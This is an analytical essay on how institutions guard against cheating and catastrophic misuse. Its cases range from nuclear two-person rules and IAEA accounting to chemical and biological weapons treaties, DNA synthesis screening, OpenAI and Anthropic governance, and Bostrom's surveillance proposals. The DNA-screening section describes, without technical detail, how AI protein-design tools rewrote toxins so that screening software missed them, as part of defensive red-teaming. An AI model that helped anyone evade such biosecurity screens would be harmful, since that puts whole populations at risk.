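In *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, Jonathan Turley (2015) argues that the book never properly defines the risks it asks people to balance. Turley had taken a side on the main example, telling Congress that Obama's appointments were flagrantly unconstitutional, but his objection does not depend on whether he was right about them. To weigh two risks, a designer needs some idea of how large each is, and Vermeule often mentions a competing risk without estimating it. When an office is empty, for example, an acting official usually does the work, so the risk is smaller than it sounds. Turley concedes that the labour board was an exception.

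Turley also answers the four charges. If judges would abandon a rule in a crisis, making it futile, they could abandon a flexible rule just as easily. Forbidding impeachable offences is not pointless just because presidents sometimes commit them. If there were a backlash, a president who claimed a radical new power of appointment would soon be back in court. Vermeule's fourth charge therefore counts against his third, because a later remedy would be available for the harm he says the precaution might cause.

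Turley's deeper complaint is that risk is the wrong measure for some things a constitution protects. People value free speech for itself, not only because censorship has bad effects, and a calculation of risks can easily leave this out. He also suspects that the neutral-sounding language of risk hides a preference for strong presidents. Vermeule dismisses the danger of recess appointments because each one is temporary, but says little about the general growth of presidential power.

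Vermeule does not claim that anyone can make these calculations precisely. In the Harvard Law School interview, he said that constitution-makers can't do much better than to gather people of sound judgement and more or less average their views. But somebody has to choose those people, and that choice is itself a second-order risk.

His method is more useful for exposing one-sided arguments than for choosing among rules. He points out that people often write constitutions just after a shocking abuse, when they are inclined to demand protection against it regardless of the drawbacks. Schneier's remark about Americans and terrorism suggests that precautions against dangerous technology will have similar origins. Someone involved in drafting them should then ask what each safeguard might damage.

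### When there is no later remedy

The appointments case could be remedied later because most of the harm was reversible. The Supreme Court's ruling put hundreds of the labour board's decisions in doubt, but a properly appointed board could decide those cases again. Officials cannot undo the release of a pathogen, so the fourth charge fails for irreversible harm.

Vermeule opposes this argument but makes the best case he can for it in his chapter *Precautionary Constitutionalism*. The chapter retells Plutarch's story of the Roman consul Publicola, who made it lawful to kill anyone who tried to become a tyrant, provided that the killer could prove the crime afterwards. The law allowed the killing before any trial because a tyrant who succeeded would be too powerful to put on trial.

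Publicola's law also illustrates Vermeule's reply, which applies Sunstein's objection to politics. The law invited private citizens to kill on suspicion, and a mistaken killing is irreversible too. A designer who wants to avoid the worst case may therefore not know which option to choose. The reply is strong when both options risk irreversible harm, as when an emergency power could stop a catastrophe or create a dictator.

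The reply is much weaker when only one of the dangers is irreversible. A rule that two officers must approve each pathogen licence may delay good research and waste money, but the agency can relax it if it proves to be a mistake. Weighing all the risks, as Vermeule recommends, would then usually favour the rule. Such a rule is consistent with his theory, because he accepts that a balanced assessment can produce precautions in particular areas and objects only to making them the general style of a constitution.

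Vermeule adopts a formula under which regulators should maximise the reduction in the risk they are targeting minus the increase in other risks. Comparing the risks can still be very difficult, because the subtraction requires a common unit. Suppose a safeguard slows research at a cost of $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. It is worth having only if the disaster would be at least as bad as losing $5 trillion. People will disagree about whether the loss is that large, and some will say that no sum of money is comparable to the end of a civilisation.

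Turley's criticism is strongest here, because the formula can't settle a disagreement about the value of what might be lost. But a legislature can't avoid the comparison, because any budget it gives the pathogen agency implicitly puts some limit on what safety is worth.

### Whether suspicion creates knaves

Vermeule's broadest version of the third charge is that a constitution designed for knaves may produce them. He takes the idea from the Swiss economist Bruno Frey, who argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that people become less willing to do right for its own sake when laws treat them as cheats. Part of Frey's evidence was that Swiss taxpayers evaded less in cantons where voters had more direct say. This is a correlation among about two dozen cantons, and those with more honest taxpayers may have been more willing to give voters a direct say.

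Crowding out could happen in several ways. A penalty might weaken a social norm that already discouraged the same behavior. Officials might infer from a strict new rule against bribery that many of their colleagues take bribes. Some would then take bribes too, and others would stop behaving well because they would feel foolish being the only honest ones. Constant suspicion might also discourage public-spirited people from seeking office, leaving more posts to untrustworthy people.

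Brennan and Buchanan's theory excludes most of this by assumption. They explain behaviour by the incentives people face rather than by changes in what people want, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. They also expect nearly the opposite of Frey's effect, that honest people will become selfish when there are too few safeguards against cheats.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired people anonymously as a "principal", who started with nothing, and an "agent", who started with 120 points. The agent could give up points, and the principal received two for each one given. First, the principal chose either to require a minimum contribution, set at 10 points in one version, or to leave the agent free. Each agent said in advance how much they would give in either case. A purely selfish agent would give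 nothing if left free and 10 points if held to the minimum, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum.

On average, agents gave 23 points when left free but 17.5 when controlled, so control reduced the principal's income from 46 points to 35. With a minimum of 5 points, the averages were about 25 and 12. With a minimum of 20, the two choices produced roughly equal results because the higher minimum made up for the lost goodwill. About seven in ten principals chose not to control when the minimum was 5 or 10, so most seem to have expected agents to give less if controlled. Many agents who gave less said they saw control as a sign of distrust.

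Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants. In results published in 2012, they found smaller hidden costs, which usually did not outweigh the benefit of control. The original averages are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a control will do.

The experiment also measured generosity between strangers in a single encounter. The agents could be mean, but they could not steal anything or endanger a third person. The averages don't show how the least generous agents behaved. A minimum of 10 points makes generous people give less, but it stops anyone from giving nothing. Unlike an employer who wants a productive workforce, a pathogen agency cares more about its least careful laboratory than about the average, so it may reasonably accept some loss of goodwill to raise the minimum.

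An agency designed for its worst official still needs its staff's goodwill, because much of security is voluntary. A technician who notices that a colleague has started working alone at night can mention it or say nothing, and an inspector is unlikely to find out which. If strict controls make staff feel that security is somebody else's job, the agency could lose such warnings without knowing it.

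### Control without insult

The damage depends partly on what people think a control means. In another version of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the experimenters imposed the minimum instead of letting the principal choose, and agents gave considerably more than when a principal had chosen to control them. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic reported in 2011 that controls also did less damage when they were not aimed at one particular agent, or when they protected something the principal already owned.

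These results favour controls set by a standing rule that applies to everyone. American nuclear weapons crews work under a two-person rule that covers senior officers as well as new recruits, so being subject to it is no judgement of anyone's character. The pathogen agency could likewise require its director to get a second signature on the same decisions as any other officer. If the director could waive the rule for trusted colleagues, everyone else would have reason to feel insulted, and a spy could escape the rule by winning the director's trust.

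Designers can also reserve the strictest controls for the most dangerous acts. In the earlier example, a second review of all 400 yearly applications took ten employees. If only 40 of them involve pathogens that could start an epidemic, a second review of just those would take one employee, and the agency could treat the other applicants with more trust. Applicants may try to avoid the strict category, for example by splitting one dangerous project into several that look harmless, so officials would need the power to consider related applications together.

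Some enforcement may support trust. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, group members could contribute to a shared fund. Contributions fell over time when members had no way to punish free riders, but were much higher when they could pay to punish them. This fits Brennan and Buchanan's view that cooperative people need protection from cheats. But the punishers were fellow members responding to what someone had done, unlike an authority that suspects everyone in advance.

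Schneier worries, much as Frey does, that large societies increasingly replace trust with enforced compliance. Uber passengers, for instance, may feel safe but learn little about whether their drivers are trustworthy. A laboratory that relied only on cameras and locks would likewise know little about whether it could trust its staff if those safeguards failed. Its staff would also need habits of care that they had practised without being forced to.

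## Institutions built to resist cheating, theft and pressure

Nuclear weapons crews have worked under strict controls and trained in careful habits for more than sixty years. They are the oldest example of an institution whose designers expected somebody to attack it. Later examples include nuclear inspections, the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and the unusual governance of some AI companies. Each had a threat model, though not always a written one, and each has failed at least once.

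### Two keys for a nuclear weapon

American rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile bunker, two officers turn their keys at the same moment, using switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another bunker must normally do the same before any missile launches. These rules guard against a lone insider who is disloyal, unstable or under someone else's control.

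The rule does not cover the president, who can order a launch alone. No other official can legally veto the order. The designers were more afraid of a slow response to a Soviet attack than of a reckless president.

They were also slow to plan for theft. In 1960 members of Congress who visited allied air bases in Europe found a lone American sentry guarding aircraft that carried nuclear bombs. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for such weapons, which are locks that keep a weapon from arming unless someone enters a code. According to Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, which makes sense because each side was safer if nobody could steal or misuse the other's weapons. But a lock still depends on its users. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force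 had set the Minuteman code to eight zeros for years so that it would never delay a launch, though the Air Force denied this.

The best-documented failure came from negligence rather than betrayal. In August 2007, airmen at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Several people who should have checked did not. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. This was social shirking of the kind Sagan described. In 2008, after learning of another mix-up with missile parts, the defence secretary dismissed the Air Force's two most senior leaders. In 2009, the Air Force put its bombers and land-based missiles under a single new command.

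In 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 missile officers over cheating in their monthly proficiency tests. The passing score was 90%, but commanders treated anything below 100% as a mark against an officer's career, so officers shared the answers. The Air Force switched to pass-fail grading. The old system was so strict that it made otherwise reliable people dishonest, roughly as Frey would have predicted.

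### Counting plutonium

Two-person control protects a state against its own personnel, while international safeguards are meant to detect cheating by the state itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all but five member countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA checks that they do not divert material from reactors and fuel plants.

The IAEA's glossary is unusually explicit about how a government might cheat. The government could falsify records, obstruct inspectors, replace real fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. The agency studies every technically plausible route to a bomb in each country, without judging whether the government intends to take it. Because this threat model is based on ability, a government can accept it without admitting that it is under suspicion.

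The system is based on two numbers. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that the agency can't rule out being enough for a bomb. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn that material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
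| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These numbers are planning figures. The significant quantity allows for losses in manufacture, so it is more than a bomb needs to contain. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* says that people often misread this figure. The conversion times assume that the state has already built the secret factories, tested the process with substitute materials and made every other part of the weapon.

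Inspectors have to notice a theft before the stolen material is converted for use in a bomb. An older edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, therefore said that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. It allowed longer intervals in countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared activity. The 2022 edition defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a bomb.

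Material is fairly easy to count when it comes in sealed fuel rods, but much harder in a plant that dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium. Inspectors add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out and what remains, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the balance has a standard error of 1% of that, or 80 kg. That error equals ten significant quantities. The missing amount would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 260 kg, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

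Monthly balances help because only about 670 kg would pass through each month, with an error near 7 kg, so inspectors could probably detect the sudden loss of 22 kg. But a patient government could take a little each month, which the agency calls protracted diversion. Cameras, seals and continuous monitoring reduce some of this risk. In 2003 Japan reported that, after 25 years, its Tokai plant had 206 kg less plutonium than its accounts showed. It later cut the figure to 59 kg by correcting its estimates. Hardly anyone suspected Japan of making bombs, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

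### What the inspectors were not looking at

Iraq had joined the treaty, and before 1991 inspectors visited its declared material about twice a year and found it all in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, and some of this work went on in buildings at Tuwaitha, the complex the inspectors visited. The agency had a legal right to ask for special inspections elsewhere but had kept to declared sites.

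After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to take the enriched uranium out of its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb between inspections. Inspectors visited only every six months, and such a conversion might take only weeks. Bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work. Inspectors learned the full story only after Iraq's defeat, when the UN Security Council gave them powers that no sovereign state would normally grant.

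The agency's governing board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and asked governments to submit designs for new plants as soon as they decided to build them. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, since tiny traces can reveal undeclared work. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes after 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards, because they altered the philosophy of verification as well as its methods. Inspectors used to check whether a state's declaration was correct, and now they also check whether it is complete.

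According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had the protocol in force in 2024. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material. The protocol gives inspectors a chance of finding secret work, but they need years of cooperation before they will say there is none.

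Finding a violation does not end it. In 1992 the agency used its new methods to analyze samples from North Korea and found that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The chemical and biological weapons conventions look like a natural experiment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate and no challenge inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

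The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly hidden in a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Outsiders learned the programme's scale from defectors, starting with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the anthrax deaths.

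The evidence that inspections would have stopped this is weaker than it looks, partly because inspections have not prevented cheating under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2023 the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, some 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal, and investigators found that its air force used sarin again in 2017. Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons, but according to British prosecutors, two of its agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury the following year. Judged only by recent use in war, the convention has a worse record than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. No member of the chemical convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

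Differences between the weapons explain much of this. Trager argues that powerful countries gave up both kinds relatively easily because they had better weapons, and that only the chemical convention got monitoring because armies thought chemical weapons were more useful on the battlefield. If so, military usefulness led to both the inspections and the violations, and we can't learn much about what inspection achieves by simply comparing the treaties.

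Timing also mattered, because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory in 1972, whereas the Cold War was over by the time governments finished the chemical convention. Biology is also harder to inspect. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and leaves specialised plants behind, while a vaccine factory has much of the equipment needed to grow a weapon and can clean its tanks in hours. The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected the draft protocol, saying the protocol would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

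The nearest thing to a test is Iraq, where UN inspectors had extraordinary access from 1991 but took until 1995 to get an admission that the country had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely by tracing imports of growth medium, of which Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq made fuller admissions only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran its weapons programmes, defected. Ordinary inspectors visiting the Soviet Union by appointment would probably have missed a lot. They might still have made the Soviet programme smaller and more expensive, since it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

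A ban can also be useful without inspectors. Trager thinks the Biological Weapons Convention has probably reduced the influence of biological weapons on world affairs, despite the Soviet violation. His reasons are that only Syria has recently claimed to have any and that scientists could not openly admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be sure what states would have built without the treaty.

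Members of the chemical convention have fixed some of its weaknesses. In 2018 they gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible for attacks, which they could do over Russia's objections because the convention allows a vote when consensus fails. In 2019 they added Novichok agents to the list of controlled substances. The biological convention's members have kept to consensus, and that treaty still has the main vulnerability it started with.

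### Screening orders for DNA

Although governments are reluctant to inspect each other, companies that make DNA to order can inspect their customers. Scientists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually buy it from one of these companies. After researchers built poliovirus from ordered DNA in 2002, companies began to ask who was buying and what for. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a "progression of reactive steps". Most suppliers now use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and a person reviews whatever the software flags.

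The software's designers had assumed that customers would order something already on the list. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI tools for protein design could rewrite a harmful protein so that the software no longer recognised it. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, their team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The tools recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reported that one tool caught only about 23% of the variants.

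The team treated this as a "zero-day", the security term for a vulnerability that defenders have had no time to fix. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how Horvitz consulted the company's security staff and borrowed the procedures of computer emergency response teams. For ten months the researchers worked confidentially with DNA suppliers, the makers of the screening tools and government officials. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the patches.

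After the upgrades, the tools caught 72% of the variants on average, according to eWeek, while Science News reported that they missed about 3%. The figures appear to differ because the 72% covers all the variants, many of which would probably do nothing, and the 3% is the share missed among those that computer models rated most likely to work.

The remaining 3% may overstate or understate the danger. The team made no proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. In a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues found that current design tools cannot reliably rewrite a protein so that it stays active and escapes detection. But an attacker who could study the screening tools would concentrate on whatever they miss. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports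 a harder test of the patched software, in which two of the four tools held up without further changes and upgrades improved the other two. The team still expects better design tools to defeat this type of screening eventually, and wants software that can predict what a sequence does.

Developers can't simply make screening tools more sensitive, because almost all orders are harmless. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins. If one order in a million is malicious and a tool wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms for each real threat. After a few years, they would probably approve everything.

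The researchers also had to decide what to publish. Full details would let other scientists check the work but could help an attacker. *Science* agreed to an arrangement in which a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Scientists who want access must say who they are and what they want it for, and an expert committee decides whether to grant it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the company gave the nonprofit an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and that the rules provide for declassifying material and for a successor if the nonprofit closes.

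This is the best example here of security practice applied to governance, but the conditions were easy. A friendly team found the weakness before any known attacker did. Only a handful of organisations had to act, and none gained from leaving the weakness unfixed. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* quotes Horvitz as expecting more weaknesses of this kind. The next repair may cost the companies concerned more.

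### The law on screening

When the *Science* paper appeared, no American law required suppliers to screen anything. Suppliers that skipped screening saved money, and careful suppliers had to compete with them. This weakest-link problem explains why large suppliers have asked for regulation. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) records a similar call in June from researchers, technologists and former White House officials.

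On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy with penalties for noncompliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who takes federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also use red teams to test both the software and the suppliers.

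A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, except for limited offline use under tested conditions. This comes close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, in which every access is checked for authorization. A licensing office rarely has the resources for that. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their laboratories, but also some reason not to report violations they find.

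The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, or suppliers that serve only them. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back machines already in use. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would increase resilience.

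A later president could also withdraw the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would put screening into law, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and cover every supplier. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty. She also warns of regulatory capture, which is a fair concern because the companies asking for the rules will help write them.

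### OpenAI's board

DNA suppliers face an outside adversary and mostly want the same thing as their regulators, whereas an AI company that sets up safety governance is trying to restrain its own future behaviour.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money, capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their stake, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors had a duty to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and investors signed documents warning that they might never see a profit. To protect the mission from the profit motive, the structure relied on the board, which had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and most of its members held no shares.

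On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors used that power to remove Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

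The formal safeguard worked as its designers intended, since nobody disputed that OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman. But the company's value lay in employees who could leave and computers that Microsoft owned, so enforcing the dismissal might have destroyed what the board was supposed to control. The designers had considered investors who wanted profits, but not employees who wanted them too or who trusted Altman more than the board.

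People who know the events well disagree about what they prove. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and had given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She and Tasha McCauley, another former director, concluded in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board found a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over safety or the pace of development, and said Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors also hurt their own case by explaining almost nothing at the time. A better-prepared board might have kept some of the staff on its side, but I doubt it could have kept most.

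OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would turn its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. It said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares. SoftBank could cut its promised investment to as little as $20 billion if the change did not happen by the end of 2025. Former employees and charities objected that a nonprofit had no right to give away control of assets it held for the public. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

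Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the nonprofit owns about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Critics noted that nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people controlled both organizations. The attorneys general may prove to be the more important safeguard, because employees can't pressure them by threatening to quit.

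### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold no shares, but they choose some of the company's directors, one out of five at first and eventually a majority. This is meant to put people on the board who don't answer to investors. The trust picked its first director in 2024.

The design spreads power more gradually than OpenAI's did, but a large enough majority of shareholders can override it by changing the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers defended this as a failsafe in case the experimental structure went wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, objected in 2024 that the company had not published how large the majority must be, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust had any real power. His objection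 is reasonable, but so is the lawyers' defense, because trustees whom nobody could remove would be a second-order risk.

Anthropic also promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause the training or release of more powerful models if it had not put matching safety measures in place. In February 2026 it withdrew this unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and that it could not meet some of the highest security standards without help from governments. It also said that the science of testing had not produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

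The argument about competitors has some force. If four companies contribute equally to a danger, one that stops removes at most a quarter of it, and less if the others speed up to take its customers. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will stop. Critics also pointed out that competition was no surprise in 2026. A promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and the company dropped this one before it had stopped a model. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, read the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

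The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, so the people bound by the promise could release themselves from it. That does not show that they acted in bad faith, or that the company will never hold a model back; two months later it restricted Mythos Preview, which it had not promised to do. But outsiders who had relied on the pledge had no way to enforce it.

### Comparing the cases

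| Case | Assumed adversary | What went wrong | Who exposed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | A lone insider | Several people skipped the same check | Airmen at the receiving base | New command, 2009 |
| Nuclear safeguards | A state that diverts declared material | Iraq worked at undeclared sites | Inspectors with post-war powers | Additional Protocol, 1997 |
| Chemical convention | A state that hides stocks | Syria kept and used sarin | Investigators, using samples and witnesses | Power to name culprits, 2018 |
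| Biological convention | A state, with the Security Council as judge | The Soviet Union built a vast programme | Defectors | None |
| DNA screening | A customer who orders a known sequence | AI-designed variants passed | Friendly researchers | Software patches within ten months |
| OpenAI | Investors who want profit | Staff and a partner could leave | Nobody needed to | Attorneys general's conditions, 2025 |
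| Anthropic | Commercial pressure | The board withdrew the pledge | The company itself | Published risk reports |

In most of these cases, the trouble came from a source the designers had overlooked. Iraq could build undeclared plants instead of defeating the accounting at its declared ones. OpenAI's founders protected the board from pressure by shareholders but not by staff. Strengthening the existing safeguards would have helped little in either case, which suggests that designers should spend some of their budget on finding out who else might attack.

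Defectors, a war, or investigators with special powers exposed the worst cheating, which routine checks had missed. This is a reason to protect people who report violations. How long a fix took seems to depend less on its technical difficulty than on who could refuse it. A few software makers agreed within months, while any member of the Biological Weapons Convention can still block a change.

These patterns are suggestive at best. There are only seven rows, and several are related, since Iraq's nuclear programme and the chemical convention's inspectors belong to the same few years of post-Cold War cooperation. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people write about institutions that failed dramatically and rarely about treaties that deterred a government from cheating. There is a bias in the other direction too, because undiscovered cheating looks like success. Until 1989 the biological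 convention would have seemed to be working much better than it was.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the failure is rare. Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon without authority since 1945. If the true chance were 3.6% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of no such detonation in 81 years, so the record alone can't confidently exclude a risk of that size. Trager makes a similar point about nuclear war.

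Near misses are more informative than accidents because there are more of them. Investigators learned more about two-person control from the Minot flight, which harmed nobody, than from decades without an accident. They could learn from it only because the airmen in Louisiana who found the warheads reported them.

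## The danger of the protective powers themselves

Most of those institutions failed because they were too weak to stop somebody, but an institution strong enough to prevent a catastrophe has powers that can be abused. To keep anyone from releasing a pathogen, its officers must be able to find out what people do in private and make them stop, and a government can turn the same abilities on journalists or an opposition party. These powers also give people a reason to take over the institution, because whoever does so, whether by election, bribery or force, gets its files, cameras and officers ready for use.

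### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom argued that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, censorship, deterrence and control of materials will not contain every dangerous technology, and only two remedies would work in general. One is preventive policing that can intercept, almost without fail, any person or small group preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to settle the gravest conflicts between states. Some dangers would require both remedies. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else.

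Bostrom illustrated the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that watching the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world economic output.

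Errors may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If one person in a million is a plotter, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each plotter, the same ratio as in the DNA screening example. The software would flag some 80 million innocent people. Bostrom expected that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter. Even reaching that ratio would require a false alarm rate a hundred times lower.

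Officers could flag fewer people by setting a higher threshold for suspicion, but they would miss more plotters. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Lian describes the same trade-off for dictators who try to predict who will oppose them. A low threshold flags more challengers but also flags innocent people and provokes a backlash.

Bostrom conceded many of the dangers himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make everyone more guarded and conventional. A captured world government might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to govern. He also thought stronger control at home could worsen conflict between states.

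Waiting to build a surveillance system until the danger is clear would avoid the system's own risks for now, but building it takes years, and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considered building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone else might later use the system to impose totalitarian rule.

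He offered this as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but did not say whether they would be desirable overall. Critics sometimes miss the distinction. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against the idea, used some wording on this point that its author admitted to a commenter was sloppy.

### Comparing two risks

Judging these powers overall requires some estimate of how likely they are to produce a permanent tyranny. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Nobody has a good way to check such a number, but an assessment that leaves it out in effect treats the risk as zero.

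Let C be the amount by which the protective powers reduce the chance of catastrophe, T the amount by which they raise the chance of permanent tyranny, and b how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Leaving aside their everyday harms and benefits, the powers are worth having only if C is greater than b × T. If they would cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10% to 2%, C is 8 percentage points.

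| Added chance of permanent tyranny | Net gain if tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe | Net gain if it is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 points | 6 points |
| 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 8 points | 0 | −8 points |

The value of b depends on the catastrophe. Survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so a permanent tyranny might well be worse. Most people would probably consider extinction worse than either.

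T is also hard to estimate because tyranny could arise without the protective powers. Bostrom argued that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis, in which case T could be negative. American surveillance since 2001 supports his view of how frightened governments behave. But an existing system also gives such a government more power.

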